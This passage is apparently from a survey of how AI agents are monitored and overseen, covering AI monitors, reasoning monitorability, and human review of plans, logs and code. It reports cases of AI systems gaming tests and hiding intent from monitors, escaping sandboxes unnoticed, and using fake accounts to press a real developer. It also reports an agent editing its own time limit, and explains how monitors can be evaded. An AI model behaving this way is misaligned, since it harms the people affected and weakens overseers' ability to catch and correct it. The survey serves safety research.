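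Control-flow integrity still holds for these agents, so text on a web page can't make them email a password if the program contains no such step. But an attacker can still use the screen to send the program down one of its existing branches, which is called *branch steering*. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie banners. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like one, and the vision model directed the click to it. They then tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation. Versions of the attack got past both, and making the checks stricter raised many false alarms.

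Steering is easiest for generic steps such as closing banners, where one wrong answer from the vision model is enough. To redirect a bank transfer, an attacker would probably have to falsify several answers in a row and predict much of the plan. If the payment went through a function such as `transfer(recipient, amount)`, a policy could still block it. To get the same protection on a screen, the system would have to translate each click into a meaningful action, such as "press Delete", before the gate checks it, which Foerster and colleagues leave to future work.

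## Experiments with AI monitors reading plans, reasoning, actions and code

A gate on tool calls applies rules written in advance. A language model monitor can also judge things that no rule mentions, such as whether an agent is pursuing a goal its user never gave it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

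### Scoring a monitor

A monitor's *sensitivity* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. As with the failure detectors for robots, lowering the score that triggers an alarm tends to raise both rates. Comparing monitors fairly therefore means setting them to the same false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and measuring which one flags more of the bad cases.

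The share of risky plans a monitor catches means little without its false-alarm rate. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, tested monitors on 1,672 plans, of which 671 were risky. GPT-5 flagged 99% of the risky plans but judged only 42.5% of all the plans correctly, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. Safiron, a small monitor that the researchers trained for this task, flagged 97.3% of the risky plans and about 7% of the harmless ones.

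Some studies combine the two rates into a single score,

g-mean² = sensitivity × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. On the plans above, GPT-5 scores about 0.05 and Safiron about 0.91. But even a monitor with a good score can be impractical when bad cases are rare. If one plan in 1,000 were risky, Safiron's rates would produce about 67 false alarms for every risky plan.

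### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o as a monitor to catch a stronger reasoning model cheating on coding tasks. During training, the stronger model had found two ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks. It either ended the program early with a code that signals success, before all the tests had run, or raised an error that made the test software skip the tests. On the same runs, GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it read only the model's actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning.

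A line that ends a program early may be ordinary code or a cheat, and the actions alone are sometimes not enough to tell which. The model often stated the line's purpose outright in its reasoning. The 95% figure comes from favourable conditions, because the cheats were frequent and repeated, and the model had no reason to hide them.

Baker and colleagues then removed those conditions by penalising the model in training whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor lost most of its advantage. This is direct evidence for the earlier warning about training against a detector of bad thoughts, and it is why the researchers advised developers not to apply such pressure to the reasoning, even if the model behaves somewhat worse as a result.

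Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, turned such comparisons into a broader evaluation in December 2025, with three kinds of test. *Intervention* tests change the task, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. *Process* tests measure whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task. In *outcome-property* tests, the monitor has to predict some property of the final response.

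A model's answers vary by chance, so in intervention tests the researchers first select questions on which the intervention changes the model's behaviour, then collect fresh answers to measure the effect. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same method, scoring the original answers would overstate the effect, because the selection favours questions where chance had exaggerated it.

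Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so a smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to oversee than a larger one that answers briefly. Comparisons between models therefore have to account for length, as the Beam report does by comparing models only at similar output lengths.

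More text doesn't always help a monitor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Bürger and colleagues found, in medical diagnosis, that a model's reasoning can also leave out an influence on its answer, even when the model needs to write that reasoning.

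### Newer models and weaker signals

AISI has tracked monitorability in its pre-release tests of models. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, used 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December AISI also had measurements, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

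One experiment tested a monitor that read only actions. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, and the researchers counted the attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results for the least protected sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT.

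The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the rate doesn't show how often the released model would try to escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that involved the most complicated actions, possibly because a long series of steps gives a monitor more to notice, while a short escape can look like ordinary work.

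A monitor that also read the reasoning might have caught more, but the same study found signs that monitors can also see less of models' reasoning than before. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. The argument that models have to write down difficult reasoning therefore covers fewer tasks than it did, although the mathematics results may not apply to planning sabotage.

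The researchers also told models to keep particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can do this when told to, not how often they do it unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, the relationship between obeying instructions about reasoning and being monitorable depended on the type of instruction and on the evaluation, so a model that can control its reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor in every respect.

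Ordinary training has had mixed effects on monitorability. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 didn't noticeably reduce it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked g-mean² during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports improvements that weren't a goal of the training. These findings are compatible with AISI's, because further training can leave one model's reasoning informative while the next generation needs less written reasoning for the same task. Penalising what the reasoning contains, as Baker and colleagues did, is a different kind of training with a known drawback.

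### Code that passes its tests but departs from its documentation

An overseer often receives finished code without the reasoning behind it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can find choices in such code that the user never approved. Part of their benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains 100 software projects, each with a detailed document describing what the software should do. They made five changes to each project that contradict its document, and every existing test still passed.

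Suppose the warehouse's document says the robot may lift a stack only if the heaviest box is below a weight limit, but the altered code checks the average weight instead. If the existing tests use only stacks of equally heavy boxes, the two versions give the same result. With boxes of 12, 7 and 30 kilograms, the documented value is 30 kilograms, but the altered code produces about 16. To find the change, a monitor has to compare the code with the document.

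AI models made the changes, and the researchers validated them by running the code:

1. They applied each change alone. The existing tests had to pass before and after it, while a new test of the documented behaviour had to pass before it and fail after it.
2. They applied all five together. Each new test had to fail with its own change present and pass without it, whether or not the other four were there.

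The first step confirms that a change is real and that the old tests miss it. The second confirms that the five changes don't mask or resemble one another. Human reviewers then checked the explanation of each change against the code and agreed on 468 of the 500.

Sun and colleagues gave eight monitors the document and the code in two forms. One was the raw project. The other came from a tool that uses fixed rules to group code into behaviours, each with a condition, an operation and a result, and to link related groups. In the example, the tool might put the test for a full stack, the averaging and the comparison with the limit side by side. The monitor also received the matching passages of the document. The table shows average scores for naming the responsible code and explaining what had changed.

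| Monitor | Location, raw | Location, organised | Change, raw | Change, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17% | 32% | 13% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 56% | 69% | 73% |
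| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 61% | 68% | 71% |

Organising the evidence helped most monitors find the code, but helped them much less to understand the change. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the code rose by 14 percentage points, while its score for explaining the change did not improve. Two other AI models gave these scores, and one of them was an earlier version of GLM-5.3, the monitor that scored highest for location. But a separate measure, which compares the lines of code without an AI judge, also ranked GLM-5.3 first.

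Even the best monitor missed many changes that contradicted a document it had been given. The task was harder in larger projects. For three of the monitors, the average overlap with the right lines fell from 0.56 in the smallest third of projects to 0.43 in the largest third.

The changes imitate choices that an agent makes without disclosing them, such as scoring answers by similarity when the document calls for an exact match. They don't imitate scheming, because they served no agent's goal and nothing in the project was meant to mislead the monitor. A scheming model could hide a change by putting it where the document is vague, or by altering the document too. The scores are therefore little help in estimating how many deliberately hidden changes a monitor would find.

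### Checking a whole plan or one step at a time

Safiron reads an agent's plan, a complete list of tool calls, before the agent carries out any of it. It returns a verdict, a type of risk and a short explanation. Huang and colleagues made the risky plans by having a language model insert a risk into harmless ones in one of four ways. The language model changed one step, replaced several consecutive steps, redirected the plan towards a harmful end, or inserted a harmful detour that returned to the original last step. A check on the outcome alone could miss the detour, since the plan still ends as the user expects.

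The test kept only the pairs of plans that all three human reviewers approved. Eight models from five developers wrote the plans, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising one model's style. However, language models also wrote Safiron's training examples, using the same four ways of inserting risks as the test, so some of Safiron's advantage over GPT-5 may come from learning in training what the test counts as a risk. Safiron named the right type of risk in only 64.6% of cases, so a person who relied on its explanation would often look for the wrong problem.

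A plan check can't cover what the agent reads later. Without a design like CaMeL, a hidden instruction in the supplier's delivery note could make the warehouse agent add a call that wasn't in its harmless plan, and only a later check can catch this. Many agents also choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so there is no complete plan to check.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-Guard, a monitor for this situation. Before each tool call, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party instruction, and whether the call is safe. Mou and colleagues also ran Safiron on the same steps. The false-alarm rates below follow from their reported accuracy and the number of safe steps in each set.

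| Source of the steps | TS-Guard: unsafe steps caught | TS-Guard: false alarms | Safiron: unsafe steps caught | Safiron: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 97% | 46% | 32% | 17% |
| ASB (several kinds of attack) | 94% | 4% | 33% | 31% |
| AgentDojo (injected instructions) | 89% | 7% | 56% | 23% |

Safiron's poor results show that a monitor trained on whole plans doesn't transfer to single steps, but not that single steps are the better place to check, because only TS-Guard was trained for this task. TS-Guard was also trained on other parts of ASB, so AgentDojo is the better test of its performance on unfamiliar material. TS-Guard's 46% false-alarm rate on AgentHarm suggests that it doesn't reliably distinguish harmless steps from harmful ones when the request itself is suspect.

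General-purpose models had a related problem with injected instructions. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step in AgentDojo but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues explain that an attack anywhere in the history made several monitors prone to flag later steps, even if the agent had ignored the attack.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how the system responds to its alarms as well as on their accuracy. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 56.2% of the time without a monitor, and the agent completed 26.9% of its users' tasks. When an alarm from the monitor TS-Guard ended the run, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time and the agent completed 20.8% of the tasks. When TS-Guard instead explained the problem to the agent and let it choose another step, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time and the agent completed 42.8% of the tasks. In a test with a different agent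 and attacks from ASB, 26.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% succeeded when it received the full explanation.

A monitor can also compare an agent's progress with the same plan for every task. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which checks whether a coding agent has found a bug, reproduced it, fixed it and tested the fix. Fixed rules detect skipped stages, repeated thoughts or actions, and long periods without progress. LivePlan blocks the agent from submitting untested code. A language model gives advice only after a rule detects a problem. On a set of difficult Python tasks, LivePlan raised the success rate of an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 from 21.8% to 34.1%, while a model that reviewed the run every five steps raised it to 28.8%. In one run, that reviewer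 wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and sent the agent back to searching.

Rules about the order of work can't detect a wrong idea if the agent carries it out in the right order. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan with another coding agent, which failed 152 of 300 tasks. In 35 of those failures, the agent triggered no rule. It had edited the wrong code, fixed the right code badly, or fixed only part of the problem. Finding these faults requires judging the content of the work, for which Wang and colleagues use a language model.

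The agent did better when this model checked it more often. With a check every three steps, it solved 24% of the tasks it had failed alone, compared with 14% with a check every 15 steps. Monitoring may also have caused some failures. The agent failed up to 12% of the tasks it had solved alone, though chance could explain some of these. All the agent's faults were unintentional, and it had no reason to resist the advice.

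### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults give researchers a known right answer, but agents' own faults may look different. Another part of AgentMonBench uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor receives the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision the user objected to and the evidence for it.

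The eight monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when given the raw record, and in 37% to 61% when the evidence was organised. For three of the monitors, the average on raw records fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The choices in the set are real, but they include only ones that users noticed.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during AISI's own testing. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

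Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but the pattern was strongest in Mythos 5.

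This differs from the cheating that Baker and colleagues studied. The agent's reasoning mentioned the attack but excused it, and a monitor that accepted the excuse would have let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor could guard against this by checking the claim against evidence from outside the agent's reasoning, for instance by looking up whether the developer's account existed before the test began.

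Awareness of testing also affects how to interpret the experiments. AISI reports that in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, researchers will see fewer bad actions than users will, and they may see different kinds. A monitor's sensitivity to bad behaviour in tests may therefore not hold in ordinary use.

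Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects it is being evaluated, but not necessarily how much that suspicion influenced it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the newer models improved because they were trained better or because they were aware of being evaluated.

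## Studies of people reviewing plans and action records

When an AI monitor raises an alarm, a person often has to decide whether something is really wrong. People also approve plans before an agent starts and accept its work when it finishes, usually without any alarm. Recent experiments with software agents have measured how well people make these decisions. Participants had minutes for each one, far more time than someone supervising a moving robot would have. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so their error rates may not match those of ordinary work.

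### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 online participants as they supervised an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one tool call in a simulated environment. One group could edit the plan, and another could approve, correct or replace each call. A third could do both, and a fourth neither. The table shows how often each group ended with the right result.

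| Task | Original plan (out of 5) | No involvement | Edit plan | Review calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
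| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed the average, but the effects on single tasks went in opposite directions. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both in one main step. The software made only one call per main step, so the second exchange never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but few participants fixed the problem by splitting the step. Those who could only review calls could not add the missing one.

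The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it made the results worse. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, so some may have removed details that the agent needed. The travel plan was also correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the calls helped, although more than three quarters of the attempts still failed. Over the whole experiment, the agent produced a wrong result in about a third of the cases where the plan had the top score (235 of 717), mostly because it filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid call.

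He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted one with a lower score. In all four groups this was true about half the time, so involvement didn't improve people's judgement. The measure is harsh in places. Trust in the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated because the plan had a flaw, even though the agent usually got the right result from it. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced, since 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it, and it never worked for any of them.

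He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant left most of them alone because "they looked fine". The fault in the currency plan was also unrelated to its meaning. Similarly, in the warehouse, "pick up boxes 0417 and 0418" reads well, and a reviewer would spot the problem only by remembering that the robot carries out one action per line. Editing plans made participants less confident in them and raised their mental workload and frustration, but didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

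### Long records and short summaries

Watching an agent act can reveal faults that its plan doesn't contain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. Each study had twelve participants, all from a large technology company. In the first study, the participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, watch the browser, take control at any time and read a record of every action with screenshots. The agent also needed their approval before doing anything irreversible.

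Of the finished attempts, one of nine at ordering a pizza gave a wrong result, as did five of ten at collecting recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two people discovered that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. The study had no group without these controls, so it can't show how much they helped.

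Participants found the written record long and repetitive. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with a coding agent read its explanations after 39% of its responses, and one searched the web for a link the agent had already given in a long reply. Even careful reading isn't always enough, because the record can be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items as added to the basket and the participant believed it, but only two were there.

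A summary is quicker to read but can leave out the fault. For example, "Look up the youth price" could describe a run that found the price or one that guessed it. In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. People could also consult the full record at any time.

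| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent had carried them out. With the specification display, participants lost track of how the parts were connected and went back to the full record more often. Each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences between displays may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

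### Checking requirements and assumptions against evidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the record. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking an icon beside it opened the relevant screenshot or passage. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the existing one. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants could use the web to check answers.

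The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples:

g = (1 − 3/(4ν − 1)) × (M₁ − M₀)/s

M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is the pooled standard deviation, and ν is the number of cases minus two. When people correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old. With a pooled standard deviation of 61.7 seconds and 26 cases, g is 0.968 × (−41.2/61.7), or −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

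| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval for time, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation of that interval also treats each answer as independent, although the same people gave several. By a standard formula, an experiment with two separate groups needs about 38 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.65, and nearly 500 in each to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Having everyone use both interfaces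 reduces these numbers, but twelve people are still far too few to detect the smaller effect reliably.

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, up from 35. The reported averages imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. With the new interface, people were also more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they found one (4.2).

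The ticks may explain some of this confidence. They followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a green tick. In the warehouse, a tick beside "corridor empty" would be useful if it linked to a sensor reading from the last second, but not if it only repeated the robot's report. Tests of AI reviewers also suggest that the source of the evidence matters. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that organised but unchecked evidence about code changes led reviewers to reject more of both the faulty and the sound changes. With results from official tests, which aren't available for new work, five of six reviewers got better at both catching faulty changes and accepting sound ones.

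The list can also be incomplete. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. This resembles proving a program correct against a specification that is missing a line. Listing assumptions helps with choices that nobody thought to specify, such as where the family lives. But the researchers wrote these lists by hand, and lists generated automatically would contain mistakes. Some participants wanted to change the requirements and assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose letting users do this while planning, and having a separate agent track the requirements during the run.

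### Reviewing code that passes its checks

Reviewers have more ways to check code than a record of web browsing, because they can run code on their own inputs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six small programming tasks. For two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the built-in checks didn't reveal. For two others, the checks failed and a comment described the fault. For the last two, the code was correct. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

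Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants handed in code with the defect still there 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. AI monitors also missed many faults in code that passed its tests.

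Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the code. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore make careful reviewers look idle. People were nearly as confident when they missed the defect as when they caught it, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the one they caught.

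After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of this. Their confidence barely changed. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

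Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code has a more limited effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written, some passages of which were falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label increased the time they spent looking at a passage by up to 60%, or about 15 seconds for 25 lines. The length of their eye movements didn't change, which suggests that they scanned the code no more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the reviewers found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped.

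The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and seven reviewers used that prompt as a statement of requirements. Khojah and colleagues describe the reviewers' gaze moving between the prompt and the code as they compared the two. This is a simple version of the specification display, with requirements that come from the person who asked for the code, not from the agent.

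Overconfidence was already a concern with earlier coding assistants. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an older study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. A more recent experiment suggests that AI isn't the only cause. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers write code with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program with or without it, and many didn't realise this, even though the researchers had said they would evaluate security.

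### Scientists who test agents before relying on them

Laboratory scientists have a further reason to examine how an agent works, because a result counts as evidence only if the method behind it is sound. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that evaluates coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The laboratory team turns ordinary work, such as computing a statistic or drawing a plot, into tasks it can repeat with different agents and prompts. It then examines the outputs, action records and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

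When the scientists closely examined some tasks that looked complete, they found that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, or that the reference they were using for comparison was flawed. Passi and Singh also cite The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which someone reading only the final result would not see.

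Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use to people who can't tell what an agent has done or when to stop it. To intervene effectively, they say, people also need to know the agent's limits, see enough of its actions and have real control over them. They warn that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent when failures are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that reviewing outputs won't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working.

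The laboratory's approach depends on scientists who know the field, choose tasks with clear criteria and can run each one many times. Most users lack these advantages; a manager who asks an agent for a single sales forecast, for example, has one result and perhaps a few minutes to check it. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority for it, and secure access to the records needed to investigate failures.

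## Records from coding and office agents in use

Most people supervise agents through the settings that their product offers. The makers of two coding agents, Anthropic (Claude Code) and OpenAI (Codex), have published figures on how this works in practice. Both agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Their users can combine four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the overseer checks | When |
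|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | One tool call, often a line of shell code | Before it runs |
| Approve a plan | Steps in words | Before the work starts |
| Automatic approval | One tool call, checked by an AI model | Before it runs |
| Review the finished change | Added and deleted lines of code | Before the code goes into use |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts without network access, in a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project folder. It asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. In OpenAI's own setup, a user can approve one action or all actions of that type for the session.

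### How often people say no

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people catch the harmful ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

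Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with their own projects.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely, but He and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that people judge plans well. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

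Independent records confirm that people often step in when an agent presents a finished plan. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who chose to publish their logs. In 14.7% of user interruptions, the agent's last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

Many users have stopped answering some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve an interpreter, such as Python or Node, and so restrict very little. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

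Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that account, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because an agent that needs no approval gets further off course before anyone reacts.

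Anthropic also found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. In SWE-chat, interruptions were more common, occurring in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while agents asked questions in about 3%. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical users, so neither result shows how often agents in general ask for help.

There is less evidence about office agents. Anthropic examined almost a million individual tool calls from agents its customers had built. Nearly half were for software engineering, while sales, finance, customer service and other fields each accounted for a few percent at most. An AI model classified 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic looked at each call in isolation,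 so the study can't show whether individually harmless calls caused harm in combination.

### Letting a classifier decide

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read files and edit the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits later. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons at length before deciding.

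On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If errors were independent, the earlier formula for repeated checks would still give a 55% chance of at least one false block in a run of 200 harmless actions. But a false block usually causes little disruption. The system tells the agent the reason, the agent tries another way, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

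The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy of the code. A better description of the command wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't show what the user meant.

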